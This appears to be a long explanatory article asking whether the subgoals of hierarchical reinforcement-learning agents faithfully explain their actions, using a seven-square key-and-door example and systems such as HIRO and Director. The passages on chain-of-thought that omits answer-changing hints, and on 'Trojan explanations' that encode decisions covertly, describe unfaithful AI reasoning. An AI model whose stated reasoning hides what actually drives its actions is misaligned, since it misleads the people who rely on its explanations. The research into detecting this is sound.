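# Whether an agent's subgoals faithfully explain its decisions

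## How a reinforcement learning agent comes to have subgoals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Some agents choose subgoals, which are intermediate targets on the way to finishing a task. For example, a simulated robot may pick a spot to walk to, and a game-playing program may pick a key to fetch before it tries the door. People who watch such an agent tend to treat its subgoals as explanations, saying that it turned left because it was going for the key. Whether that explanation describes the process that produced the turn, or only sounds right, depends largely on how the designers built the agent and what they rewarded it for.

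### States, rewards and policies

An agent acts in steps. At each step it receives a description of its situation, the state s, and picks an action a. The environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

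G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

In a simple example, an agent starts in the middle of a room seven squares wide, with a yellow key on the leftmost square and a door on the rightmost. The agent can step left or right, and it picks up the key by stepping onto it. Reaching the door with the key opens the door and ends the episode (one run of the task). This gives a reward of 1, the only reward in the task. The state consists of the agent's position and whether it holds the key. The best route is three steps left and then six right, so the reward arrives on the ninth step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return from the start is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

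An untrained agent that steps at random has a 1 in 512 chance of making those nine moves in a row. It will eventually get through the door by some longer route, which is good enough in a room this small but not in larger tasks. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders and cross the screen to a key before scoring anything. The key is worth 100 points and the door it opens another 300. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) reports a score of 0 for the basic deep Q-network and an average of 4.16 for the best system of the time. Agents like these almost never see a reward to learn from (the problem of exploration). When a reward does come, it is hard to tell which of the many earlier actions earned it (the problem of credit assignment).

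### Managers and workers

Splitting the agent into a manager and a worker can ease both problems. The manager, mgr(g | s), picks a subgoal g based on the state s, and the worker, wkr(a | s, g), picks actions a to reach it. The idea goes back at least to the "feudal" reinforcement learning that Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1993. Because the manager chooses only occasionally, it makes just a handful of decisions in a long task, and a random subgoal moves the agent much further than a random action.

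Suppose the manager in the seven-square room can emit one of two symbols, KEY or DOOR. The agent starts in the middle without the key. The manager receives this state and emits KEY. The worker receives the state and KEY, and steps left. KEY stays in force as the worker keeps stepping left, and on the third step the agent picks up the key. The worker then gets an internal reward for reaching the subgoal. The manager receives the new state, in which the agent holds the key, and emits DOOR. The worker takes six steps right, the door opens, and the environment gives the reward of 1. In total, the worker has made nine choices and the manager has made two.

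Kulkarni and colleagues built an agent, h-DQN, that worked roughly this way in Montezuma's Revenge. Its manager chose among on-screen objects supplied by a custom-built detector. Its worker received the last four frames of the game and a mask marking the chosen object. In one recorded run, the manager first picked the key, and the worker ran into a skull, which ended the episode. The manager then picked the bottom-right ladder, the key and the top-right door, and the worker reached all of them. The worker had first trained on randomly chosen goals for about 2.3 million steps. After the manager and worker had trained together for about 2 million more, the agent was earning around 400 points an episode.

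The worker usually sees the state s as well as the subgoal g. It needs s because the symbol KEY doesn't encode how far away the key is, or whether there is a skull in between. But s also contains everything the manager used to pick g. A worker could therefore learn to go left when it lacks the key and right when it has it, whatever subgoal the manager emits. This worker would produce exactly the nine actions above. A screen showing the current subgoal would read KEY for three steps and DOOR for six, and every action would fit the subgoal shown, even though the subgoal had no effect on any of them.

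The same point has a compact form. At any step where the manager chooses afresh, the two parts together amount to a single policy:

π(a | s) = Σ_g mgr(g | s) · wkr(a | s, g)

Many different pairs of manager and worker produce the same policy π, so no one can tell from states and actions alone which pair produced them.

### Options and target states

These methods are called hierarchical reinforcement learning, and researchers have built the split in two main ways. One is the options framework, in which the manager chooses from a set of sub-policies. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) define an option as a policy for acting, a rule for where the option may start, and a function giving the probability that it stops in each state. Usually, the manager picks an option, the option's policy acts until the option stops, and the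 manager picks again.

Here the manager typically outputs only an index, such as "option 3". Some methods tie each option to a target, such as a bottleneck, which is a state the agent must pass through to reach new territory. The overview's examples include a doorway and a key that unlocks a door. Other methods give the options no target. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) trained the sub-policies, their stopping rules and the choice among them all on the task reward, and the designer had to specify only the number of options. "Option 3" then means whatever its sub-policy does. The options can still be legible. In a test world of four connected rooms, the learned options tended to stop near the doorways, where a person would probably have put the subgoals.

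Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) note in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that options learned in this way tend to collapse, either into one option that does the entire task or into a manager that switches options at every step. In either case, a person trying to follow the agent learns little from seeing which option is active. Researchers usually add terms to the training objective to prevent this collapse.

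In a goal-conditioned hierarchy, the manager emits a target state, and a single worker learns to reach whatever target it receives. The standard example is HIRO, which Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tested on simulated four-legged robots. Every c steps the manager outputs g, the change it wants in the robot's position and joints. The worker's reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

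−‖s + g − s′‖

which is the distance still to go, with a minus sign. Between the manager's choices, a fixed rule replaces g with s + g − s′, so that the target stays put while the robot moves. In the seven-square room, with the squares numbered from the left, a manager that wants the agent on the key's square would emit −3 at square 4. One step left turns the subgoal into −2 and pays the worker −2; the next two steps pay −1 and 0. The manager, for its part, earns the task rewards that come in over its c steps.

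The designers decided in advance that the number −3 would represent a distance in squares. KEY is a descriptive label that a person attaches to it.

What a given g leads to still depends on the worker, and the worker keeps changing during training. Old records of the form "the manager asked for this and that happened" go out of date. HIRO deals with this by rewriting them: it compares ten candidate goals and stores the one under which the current worker would most likely have taken the recorded actions. So the manager learns partly from goals assigned after the fact. (This happens only in training. When the agent acts, the goal comes before the action.)

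In FeUdal Networks, a manager sets goals for a worker in a space of states that the manager itself learns, so the numbers in a goal have no meaning fixed from outside. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose not to train the whole network at once on the task reward because the manager's goals would then be "just internal latent variables of the model". They train the manager to output directions in which the agent moved before it received higher returns than the manager had estimated, and they give the worker a bonus for moving in the direction it receives.

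The worker in FeUdal Networks receives the task reward in addition to the weighted bonus, whereas Dayan and Hinton had wanted to hide the task reward from the lower levels completely. This choice affects how well the subgoal explains the worker's decisions, because the task reward trains the worker to ignore the subgoal wherever doing so raises the score. Klissarov and colleagues observe that nobody has yet examined this trade-off thoroughly. *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports its best results from a worker trained on a combination of the two rewards. An update that November adds that an agent with no manager, trained with a shaped reward, did as well on Montezuma's Revenge, and that the manager's decisions did not seem to contribute much.

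### Where a subgoal can be found

In all of these systems, the subgoal is a numerical output that one part of the agent passes to another, so anyone can record it while the agent runs. A target position is easy to interpret but a direction in a learned space is hard to, which is why later agents such as Director include a decoder that turns the numbers into pictures.

A subgoal can also be a sentence passed between modules. For example, the manager module outputs "fetch the key" and the worker module acts on those words. When the task itself doesn't involve language, researchers call such a pair a latent language policy. Klissarov and colleagues describe natural language as the most widespread way of defining skills in agents built on large language models, so this is probably the form of subgoal most people now encounter.

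An agent may also have no separate manager whose subgoals can be recorded. A single network can represent a subgoal as a pattern in its internal activity, which researchers usually look for with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a human-chosen concept from that activity. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The probes predicted, for each square, which way the agent would later push a box, and the researchers could steer the agent by altering its internal activity.

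In the clearest recent case, *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google trained networks to predict the next action of other agents, which were visiting coloured locations in a set order. The training data contained no rewards or goals, but a probe could identify from the network's activity which location an agent was heading for. The researchers then trained a small adjustment for each location, applied to the activity about halfway through the network. Switching on an adjustment made the network itself head for that location, and switching them on in the right order let it complete longer sequences of locations than any in its training data. Another network learned to produce similar adjustments without being given the locations. Reinforcement learning using these adjustments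 solved tasks with rare rewards where ordinary reinforcement learning, which works one action at a time, failed.

Klissarov and colleagues conclude from cases like this that the algorithm makes learning hierarchical, and that the agent doesn't need two visible parts.

### What researchers wanted subgoals for

Researchers developed these methods mostly to improve learning. The overview sorts the methods for finding subgoals and options into fifteen families and compares them on credit assignment, exploration and transfer to new tasks, but not on interpretability. According to the overview, the field's main open problem is discovery, meaning how an agent can find useful subgoals for itself, and it is still unclear what makes a subgoal good.

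Even if subgoals help an agent learn, that is also only weak evidence that they direct its decisions once it is trained. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examines four simulated-robot tasks on which HIRO did well and ordinary agents made almost no progress. The researchers also trained a "shadow" agent with no manager, which drew 30 percent of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. When given rewards summed over a few steps, the shadow agent roughly matched HIRO on every task except a maze, where it fell slightly short. The researchers attributed most of the benefit of hierarchy to exploration, because pursuing subgoals had led the agent to useful places. The result covers four tasks and a few designs, and it doesn't show whether HIRO's own worker follows its subgoals, but it does show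 that a high score isn't enough to establish that it does.

Subgoals might also make agents understandable, because people can follow a sequence such as "reach the stairs", "descend to the first floor" but not a walking robot's raw actions, which are forces at its joints. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could check and correct an agent's reasoning at the level of subgoals, but add that only some hierarchical methods produce behaviour of this kind. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) classes hierarchical policies as "inherently understandable", meaning that a reader can explain each decision from the policy's form alone. Saulières also points out that researchers designed these policies for performance and that only 12 of the 20 works listed focus on interpretability. The label seems too strong for agents like h-DQN, which is one of the 20. The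 manager's choice of the key is easy to read, but the worker is a neural network that takes the whole screen as input, and the step from "key" to "left" happens inside it.

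## What a faithful account of a decision would have to be

A viewer who sees KEY on the screen and a step to the left will probably say that the agent went left to get the key. That explanation is faithful if it is true of the process that produced the step, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that research on language systems often failed to distinguish the two. In their worst case, a judge reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it. The judge will rely on the explanation more if it is more convincing.

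### Convincing, useful and true

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) built a system designed to give plausible explanations, not necessarily faithful ones. They had 60 people play the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river, and say aloud why they made each move. They then trained a network on more than 2,000 of these remarks to turn a game state and an action into a reason. The network explained one step left by saying it was moving "so I can jump onto the next log", which reads like a subgoal.

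In a study with 128 people, the generated reasons scored well above reasons picked at random from the players' remarks. One statement they rated was that the reason helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. But human players had made the moves in the videos, so there was no artificial agent whose decisions the reasons could explain. Another 65 people compared two versions of the system, one that received only the squares around the frog and one that received the whole board. They had more confidence, by 48 to 15, in an agent that gave the whole-board reasons, although a learning agent could play well from the squares around the frog alone.

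Checking explanations against reference answers has a similar weakness, because the reference records what somebody thinks the reason should be. In *Why2Speak* (2026), the share of stated reasons that matched a reference label rose from 0.378 to 0.474 after reinforcement learning aimed at faithfulness. The paper cautions that a match doesn't show that the reason reflects the computation behind the decision.

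An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the program reached its answers.

Whether subgoals improve task performance is also separate from whether they faithfully explain decisions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, study models that take in camera images and write out some reasoning before they move a robot or a car. They call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the policy picks its action. HIRO's subgoals were functional during training, whether or not its worker follows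 them. In the seven-square room, a subgoal could be faithful without being functional. Suppose the manager wrongly emits DOOR at the start, and a worker that follows its subgoals walks three squares right to a door it can't open. "It went right because it was heading for the door" would faithfully explain the worker's decision, even though going right didn't help it complete the task.

Researchers who explain reinforcement learning agents also test an explanation's fidelity separately from whether it helps anyone improve the agent. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they usually test fidelity by removing the inputs that an explanation marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls.

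### Faithfulness as an equation

Foutter and colleagues give faithfulness a mathematical definition. Write o for what the policy observes, a for the action, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the steps of reasoning. In their driving system these are a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "turn right". Any policy that writes the steps in order and then acts has the form

π(a, z | o) = π(z₁ | o) · π(z₂ | z₁, o) · π(z₃ | z₁, z₂, o) · π(a | z₁, z₂, z₃, o)

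where z stands for the three steps together. This is just the chain rule of probability, and it holds whether or not the policy is faithful. The observation o appears in every factor, so the network can consult it afresh when it picks the action. A faithful policy, on their account, is a chain in which each item depends only on the one before:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

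To say what this means for the causes of an action, they use interventions. The notation do(z₂ = z₂′) means that an experimenter overwrites the second step with z₂′, whatever the policy had written there, and lets the rest of the process run on. The policy is mechanistically faithful if

p(a | do(z₂ = z₂′), o, z₁) = E[ p(a | z₃) ], with z₃ drawn from p(z₃ | z₂′)

and if the matching equation holds for an overwrite at each of the other steps. The left side is the probability of action a after the overwrite, given the observation and the first step. On the right, E is an average over the third steps that z₂′ can lead to. Neither o nor z₁ appears there, so once the experimenter has fixed the second step they make no further difference to the action.

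With a single subgoal g and a state s, nothing comes between the subgoal and the action, and the average drops out:

p(a | do(g = g′), s) = p(a | g′)

Suppose a worker in the seven-square room steps left on KEY and right on DOOR. If an experimenter overwrites KEY with DOOR at the start, the worker steps right, as it would with the key in hand, so the equation holds. The equation fails for a worker that ignores its subgoal and goes left whenever it lacks the key, because that worker steps left at the start under either symbol.

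Taken literally, the equation is too strict for most useful workers. Suppose that the key's place changes between episodes and that the state includes it. A worker that obeys KEY now has to look at the state to find out which way to go. Its action depends on s as well as g, so it fails the test while doing precisely what the manager asks. A more sensible requirement splits the state into the part u that the worker needs in order to reach its target (here the positions of the agent, the key and the door) and the remainder m (whether the agent holds the key):

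p(a | do(g = g′), u, m) = p(a | g′, u)

The worker can look up where the key is, but it must not decide whether to fetch it. This seems closer to what Foutter and colleagues have in mind. In their example, an experimenter overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", and the observation must then have no way to bring back the original lane-keeping action. The car still has to see the road to turn. These two uses of the observation won't always be separable, because a skull on the path affects both how to reach the key and whether to go for it at all.

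Because interventions like these are impractical to build into training, Foutter and colleagues also define a behavioural test that needs only recordings. For chosen pairs of items in the chain, a judge marks R = 1 if the later item fits the earlier one and R = 0 if it doesn't. The consistency F of the whole record is the product of the marks, so a single misfit brings it to zero. With one subgoal there are two pairs to check:

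F = R(s, g) · R(g, a)

KEY fits a state in which the agent has no key, and a step left fits KEY, so F = 1. Foutter and colleagues argue that a mechanistically faithful policy always scores 1 if the judge makes no mistakes. They assume in their proof that each step brings about what its words ordinarily mean. If a manager and a worker both swap the two symbols, the manager emits DOOR when the agent lacks the key, and the worker steps left on DOOR. The subgoal still controls every move and the intervention equation holds exactly, but F = 0 throughout.

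The converse fails too, as they point out, because a policy can write consistent steps and compute its action in another way. The worker that ignores its subgoal is an example. All its moves fit the displayed subgoal, so F = 1 throughout, but they fit because manager and worker both respond to whether the agent holds the key. More recordings of the same kind would not reveal that the worker ignores its subgoal, but overwriting KEY with DOOR once would.

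Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, which rules such cases out. They did not defend this assumption, and it is false in the seven-square room. The obedient worker and the one that ignores its subgoal make the same nine moves by different processes, so a method that explained both in the same words would be wrong about one of them.

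### The argument from subgoal to explanation

To get from a displayed subgoal to a true explanation, a viewer has to assume four things:

1. The agent produces the subgoal before it acts.
2. The action depends on the subgoal, with no important bypass. A bypass is any route by which observations influence the action without passing through the subgoal, and it is important if it settles which target the agent pursues.
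3. The label on the subgoal matches what the subgoal makes the worker do, in new situations as well as familiar ones.
4. The subgoal covers what the person asking wants to know.

If all four conditions hold, "it was going for the key" is a true explanation of why the agent stepped left. Any of them can fail in the seven-square room even when the screen shows KEY for three steps and DOOR for six.

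**The subgoal must come before the move.** Suppose an agent has no manager, and a separate program prints KEY after each step left and DOOR after each step right. Every label fits its move because the program picks it afterward to fit. The program would print KEY even if the agent stepped left by mistake when it already had the key. HIRO's rewritten training goals are also picked afterward to fit the worker's moves, so a log of them would make the worker seem to follow its goals more closely than it did.

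Explaining a policy from outside can still be informative. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses five language-model agents to answer people's questions about a policy. The agents call tools that work out which state variables mattered or what would have happened otherwise. Such answers can be as good as the tools behind them, but they don't show that the policy had a subgoal.

**The action depends on the account.** Suppose that before every move, a language model reads the state and writes a subgoal such as "fetch the key from the far left" or, later, "carry the key to the door". The language model isn't connected to the worker, which receives only the state and has learned the nine moves without help. Deleting the language model would remove the sentences from the screen but wouldn't change the worker's moves. An engineer could find the missing connection by reading the code.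 A worker that receives its subgoal but ignores it has the same defect, which is much harder to spot because the connection exists.

For the account to be faithful, a subgoal's label has to fit what the worker has learned to do. In the original room the key is always on the leftmost square, and the state doesn't include its position, so an obedient worker learns to go left on KEY. If the key is moved to the sixth square, the manager still emits KEY, the worker still obeys, and the agent walks away from the key to the left-hand wall. "Go left" was already the accurate label in the original room, but nobody could have told from the agent's behavior there.

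Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe a related problem in text classifiers built rather like a manager and a worker. A selector picks some words from a text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The selector could still signal its answer through the position of the words or the number of commas among them, and a reader who took the words at face value would misunderstand the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether this could happen, they trained another classifier on the pattern of selected positions, without the words. For one system that classified film reviews, this second classifier predicted the decision 69 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. This shows that the pattern carries information about the decision, but not that the predictor uses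 it.

They conclude that an account can be right about the causes and still mislead, so they also ask that the process behave as people will expect from the explanation. This complicates Jacovi and Goldberg's advice in the earlier paper to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. That advice is sound for testing whether a subgoal controls the action, but whether the subgoal should be called "key" depends partly on what people mean by the word.

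**It answers the question.** Suppose an account meets the other conditions, and the viewer asks why the agent went for the key instead of straight to the door. KEY explains why the agent stepped left rather than right, but not why the manager emitted KEY. One manager might emit it because the agent has no key, and another might always emit it first. The two would behave alike until an episode began with the agent already holding the key. Jacovi and Goldberg note that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and often leave the alternative unspoken. "Because he was thirsty" explains why someone drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

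An account can leave something out without being false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues this about the reasoning that language models write before answering. Zaman and Srivastava added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer of one of three small models, the written reasoning failed to mention it at least 80 percent of the time. A common test counts all reasoning that omits such a hint as unfaithful, but Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of it is only incomplete. When one model had 16 attempts, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 0.9. When hints were hidden in the formatting, extra attempts hardly made the small models more likely to mention them. The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning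 is fair, but reasoning that omits the professor still doesn't tell a reader whether the professor's opinion decided the answer.

### Degrees of faithfulness and the choice of interventions

The agent either produced a subgoal before acting or it didn't, but the other premises can hold to different degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should grade faithfulness in general, because an explanation is simpler than the process it describes and must be wrong somewhere. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and would rather ask for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. Their argument applies more to a subgoal's label than to the subgoal itself, because KEY is a quantity that the agent actually computes, and a worker could in principle depend on it completely.

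Dependence can also be partial. Zaman and Srivastava split the effect of a change in the input into an indirect part, which passes through the written reasoning, and a direct part, which does not. In the seven-square room, suppose the change is that the agent starts with the key in hand. To find the direct effect, an experimenter gives the agent the key but holds the subgoal at KEY. To find the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves the agent without the key but replaces KEY with DOOR, the subgoal the manager would have emitted after the change. Each effect is the resulting increase in the probability of a step right. The obedient worker has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 1, the worker that ignores its subgoal has the reverse, and a real worker may fall anywhere in between. In the language models, the professor's hint often had direct and indirect effects of similar size.

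*Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) likewise measures bypass as a quantity, 1 minus an index of how much the answer depends on the network's activity at the reasoning text. Averaged over layers, the index ranged from 0 to 0.12 across eleven language models. A model with a low index may still have used the text, since the network may already have copied the information elsewhere.

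Any such score also depends on which interventions the experimenter tries. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and treated the smaller network as an explanation of the original. The test swapped in values from a second image at matching places in both networks and checked whether the networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 98.4 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but 55.9 percent of the time when that chance was 50 percent. Both figures are correct for the interventions tested. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) sets out a stricter standard, in which theorists call an explanation "strong" only if it holds under every intervention on its variables.

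According to *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), researchers should intervene on the parts that an explanation leaves out as well as the parts it includes, to check that the omitted parts make no difference. Here, that means swapping the subgoal, and also holding the subgoal at KEY while changing whether the agent has the key.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. An explanation is faithful if it predicts the effect of each intervention to within ξ, and if training has prepared the model for the situations that the interventions create. For a model to count as inherently interpretable, its named variables must also take part in the computation, have accurate names, and account for a set share of the output. This last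 condition limits the bypass. None of these conditions matches the fourth premise, because KEY could account for the whole of a step and still leave the viewer's question unanswered.

The demand that training cover the interventions conflicts with the third premise, which asks for a label that holds in new situations. If experimenters keep the key where it was in training, "go left" and "fetch the key" predict the same actions, so either label passes. If they move the key, the agent may go wrong just because the situation is unfamiliar. The better test depends on how the viewer will use the label. Someone who will rely on it after the key has moved needs to know if it fails there, whatever the cause.

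Unfamiliar situations are more of a problem for the question of control. A worker that has only ever received DOOR while holding the key might do anything when it receives DOOR without the key, and an odd move there would be poor evidence about what guides it in ordinary play. This is less of a problem in h-DQN, where the worker practised on randomly chosen goals, so an experimenter can swap its subgoal without putting it in a wholly new situation.

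## Turning a subgoal into something a person can read

The subgoal KEY is easy to read because a designer chose the word and defined what counts as reaching it. HIRO and FeUdal Networks use numerical subgoals, so researchers need a readout to show them to a person. A readout is the form in which a subgoal appears on the screen, such as an image, a symbol or a sentence.

Readouts differ in whether editing them would change what the agent does. Replacing the symbol KEY changes the worker's input, but repainting a picture that another program drew from the subgoal would not affect the worker. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) proposes that a goal-based explanation should cover which goal the agent selected and how that goal affected its action. Such a picture can help a viewer see which goal the agent selected, but it plays no part in how that goal affects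 the action.

### Symbols and numbers that people define

The simplest way to get a readable subgoal is to let the manager choose only among things that people have already named or measured. But then the manager can't express anything the designers left out. If subgoals in the seven-square room could only be positions, the manager could emit "square 1" but not "hold the key", and a viewer would have to guess why it chose square 1.

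The simulated robot that Stein (2021) describes in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* also chooses among places, but it comes with readable reasons for each choice. It has to reach a given point in a building it hasn't fully seen. Each subgoal is a frontier, a boundary between seen and unseen space, and choosing one means going there to explore what lies beyond. From a panoramic image, a neural network estimates three numbers for each frontier: the probability P that a route to the destination lies behind it, the expected distance R_S if there is one, and the expected cost R_E of exploring and turning back if there isn't. The robot then picks the frontier with the lowest expected cost:

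Q = D + P · R_S + (1 − P) · (R_E + Q′)

D is the distance to the frontier, and Q′ is the expected cost of the best remaining option if this frontier is a dead end. For example, a frontier 5 metres away with P = 0.8, R_S = 20, R_E = 10 and Q′ = 40 has an expected cost of 5 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (10 + 40) = 31 metres.

If someone asks why the robot didn't go to another frontier, Stein's program lists the changes to these numbers that would have made it do so. It keeps the list short and blocks any contribution from numbers that aren't on it when working out the changes, so the explanation doesn't rely on a change the person never sees. Stein trained the network with the same procedure that generates the explanations. In environments based on real floor plans, the robot's average cost was 9.1 percent below that of a planner without learning, and 12.7 percent below after interventions that used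 the explanations to correct bad choices.

Editing P can change where this robot goes, because the planner calculates its choice from P. But the explanation doesn't show why the network produced that value of P. Stein gives the example of a building where green markings lead towards the destination. A robot that had learned this might report a high probability for one corridor, but the explanation wouldn't mention the markings.

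### Programs that reason with named goals

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents make all their decisions using named goals. People write the goals, the plans for achieving them and the conditions under which each plan applies. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) represents such a program as a tree. In its main example, an agent has the goal of getting coffee and three ways to do it. The agent can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, better coffee from its colleague Ann's office if she is in, or good coffee from the shop if it has money.

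Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. To explain why it fetched the card, Winikoff's method collects six items from the tree. One is the desire to get kitchen coffee. Three are beliefs: the agent has its own card, a staff card is available, and Ann is not in her office. Two are preferences, for its own card over a colleague's and for kitchen coffee over shop coffee.

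The beliefs are as faithful as an explanation is likely to get, because they are conditions that the program checks when it selects a plan. If Ann had been in, the office plan would have been available to the agent. It is less certain that the preferences are faithful. The method treats any available plan that the agent didn't choose as one it valued less, so a program that picked at random among the available plans would get the same explanation. Winikoff notes that programmers can add explicit values to the tree, which allows more precise reasons.

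The meaning here comes from the programmer, who has to write the tree by hand. Renaming a goal throughout the tree would change every explanation that mentions it without changing the agent's behaviour, so even in this favourable case a reader has to trust the programmer to have chosen accurate names.

An agent can also build its own subgoals out of symbols that people supply. The agent in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2022) moves around a 25-by-25 grid and has to pick up different types of items in a fixed order. Its ten sensors detect what lies on nearby squares and whether it has just picked something up. From experience, the agent learns rules such as "if a type-1 item is on the right and the agent turns right, the item will be in front". Each rule's probability is how often it held in the agent's history. The agent chains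 rules into policies and scores each chain by multiplying the probabilities of its rules.

A chain that ends in picking up a type-3 item often fails because the agent must pick up a type-2 item first. The agent searches for combinations of sensor readings that, once reached, make its existing chains succeed more often. In the experiments, the success rate had to rise by at least 20 percentage points. The agent gives each combination it finds a new symbol and adds it to the conditions of its rules. Demin and Ponomaryov write one such symbol as HasType2. When the agent chooses an action, it reads these symbols directly to determine which subgoal it hasn't yet achieved.

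In this system, the agent formed its subgoals by combining terms from a sensor vocabulary that people supplied. The English name of a subgoal is a gloss on its definition. HasType2, for example, is defined as true if the agent has stood on a type-2 item with the pick-up sensor on since it last finished the task. A reader who doubts the name can look up that definition, which isn't possible with a direction in a learned space.

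If no learned chain fits the situation, the agent moves at random, and no subgoal explains the move. This happened when the items were out of sensor range. The number of possible rules can also grow exponentially with the number of sensor readings, and the experiments allowed only one reading per rule condition, apart from the invented symbols. A camera image has thousands of pixels, and no one has named the combinations that matter. Demin and Ponomaryov tested at most three types of item and call their results preliminary.

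### How Director turns a goal into a picture

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, an early attempt to get readable subgoals from camera images without defining the goals by hand. The agent learned its own goal space, and the researchers then converted its goals into images.

Director starts with a world model, a network that compresses the history of images and actions into a vector s of 1,024 numbers and predicts what will happen next. The network is trained jointly to predict the next s, predict the reward, and reconstruct the real image from s using an image decoder.

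A second pair of networks, the goal autoencoder, reduces the number of goals the manager can choose from. Its encoder compresses s into a code with eight rows, each holding one of eight options, so there are about 17 million possible codes. Its decoder expands a code back into 1,024 numbers. Hafner and colleagues also tried letting the manager choose the 1,024 numbers directly, which worked surprisingly well in some environments but failed in those with rarer rewards.

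Every eight steps, the manager picks a code and the goal decoder expands it into a goal g. The worker receives g and the current s, and it picks the actions for the next eight steps. The manager earns the task reward plus a smaller bonus for reaching states that the goal autoencoder reconstructs badly, which tend to be new ones. In the standard version the worker earns nothing from the task, unlike the worker in FeUdal Networks. Its only reward is for making the next state s′ similar to the goal:

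r = (g / m) · (s′ / m)

The dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and m is the length of the longer vector. If the two vectors are equally long, r is the cosine of the angle between them. For example, with vectors of two numbers instead of 1,024, a goal of (5, 0) gives the worker a reward of 1 at (5, 0), 0.6 at (3, 0) and 0 at (0, 5). The reward at (10, 0) is only 0.5, so the worker gains nothing by overshooting.

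To make the goal readable, Hafner and colleagues feed g into the image decoder as well:

manager → code → g → worker → action

g → image decoder → picture

The picture comes from g, the same goal that the worker receives. The manager picks g before the worker acts on it, so Director meets the requirement that the subgoal precede the action. But neither the manager nor the worker receives the picture.

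### What Hafner and colleagues saw

In the ant maze task, a four-legged robot uses a camera on its body and its sense of its own joints to find an object among coloured walls. It earns a reward only while touching the object. In one illustrated episode, the subgoal pictures first show a purple wall in the middle of the maze. Once the robot gets there, they show the reward object and then the brown wall behind it, which leads the robot to step onto the object. The manager chose more intermediate goals early in training, and fewer, more distant ones later.

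The pictures from DMLab, a set of three-dimensional first-person environments, look less like places. When the agent collects the reward object, the game plays an animation and teleports the agent to a random location. The manager's goals show this animation. It would look like visual noise to someone who doesn't know the game, but it is a reasonable goal because the agent can only see the animation by collecting the object.

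Crafter is a survival game with an inventory display at the bottom of the screen. The decoded goals show higher counts of wood and stone, then wooden tools. They also show a cave when the agent needs stone, and a small cave or island at nightfall, when monsters appear. For Walker, a two-legged simulated body, the goals show a forward-leaning pose with both feet off the ground and a shifted floor pattern, and the worker produces the leg movements.

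Hafner and colleagues conclude that Director chooses "semantically meaningful goals" across these domains, using the same settings and no domain-specific knowledge. Their pictures support this reading, but they come from selected episodes, and the paper does not report how many goals a person could recognise or how often the worker reached the state in the picture. An episode in the ant maze lasts 3,000 steps, enough for 375 choices of goal, so "first the purple wall, then the object" is a person's summary of many successive goals.

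### What a decoded picture leaves open

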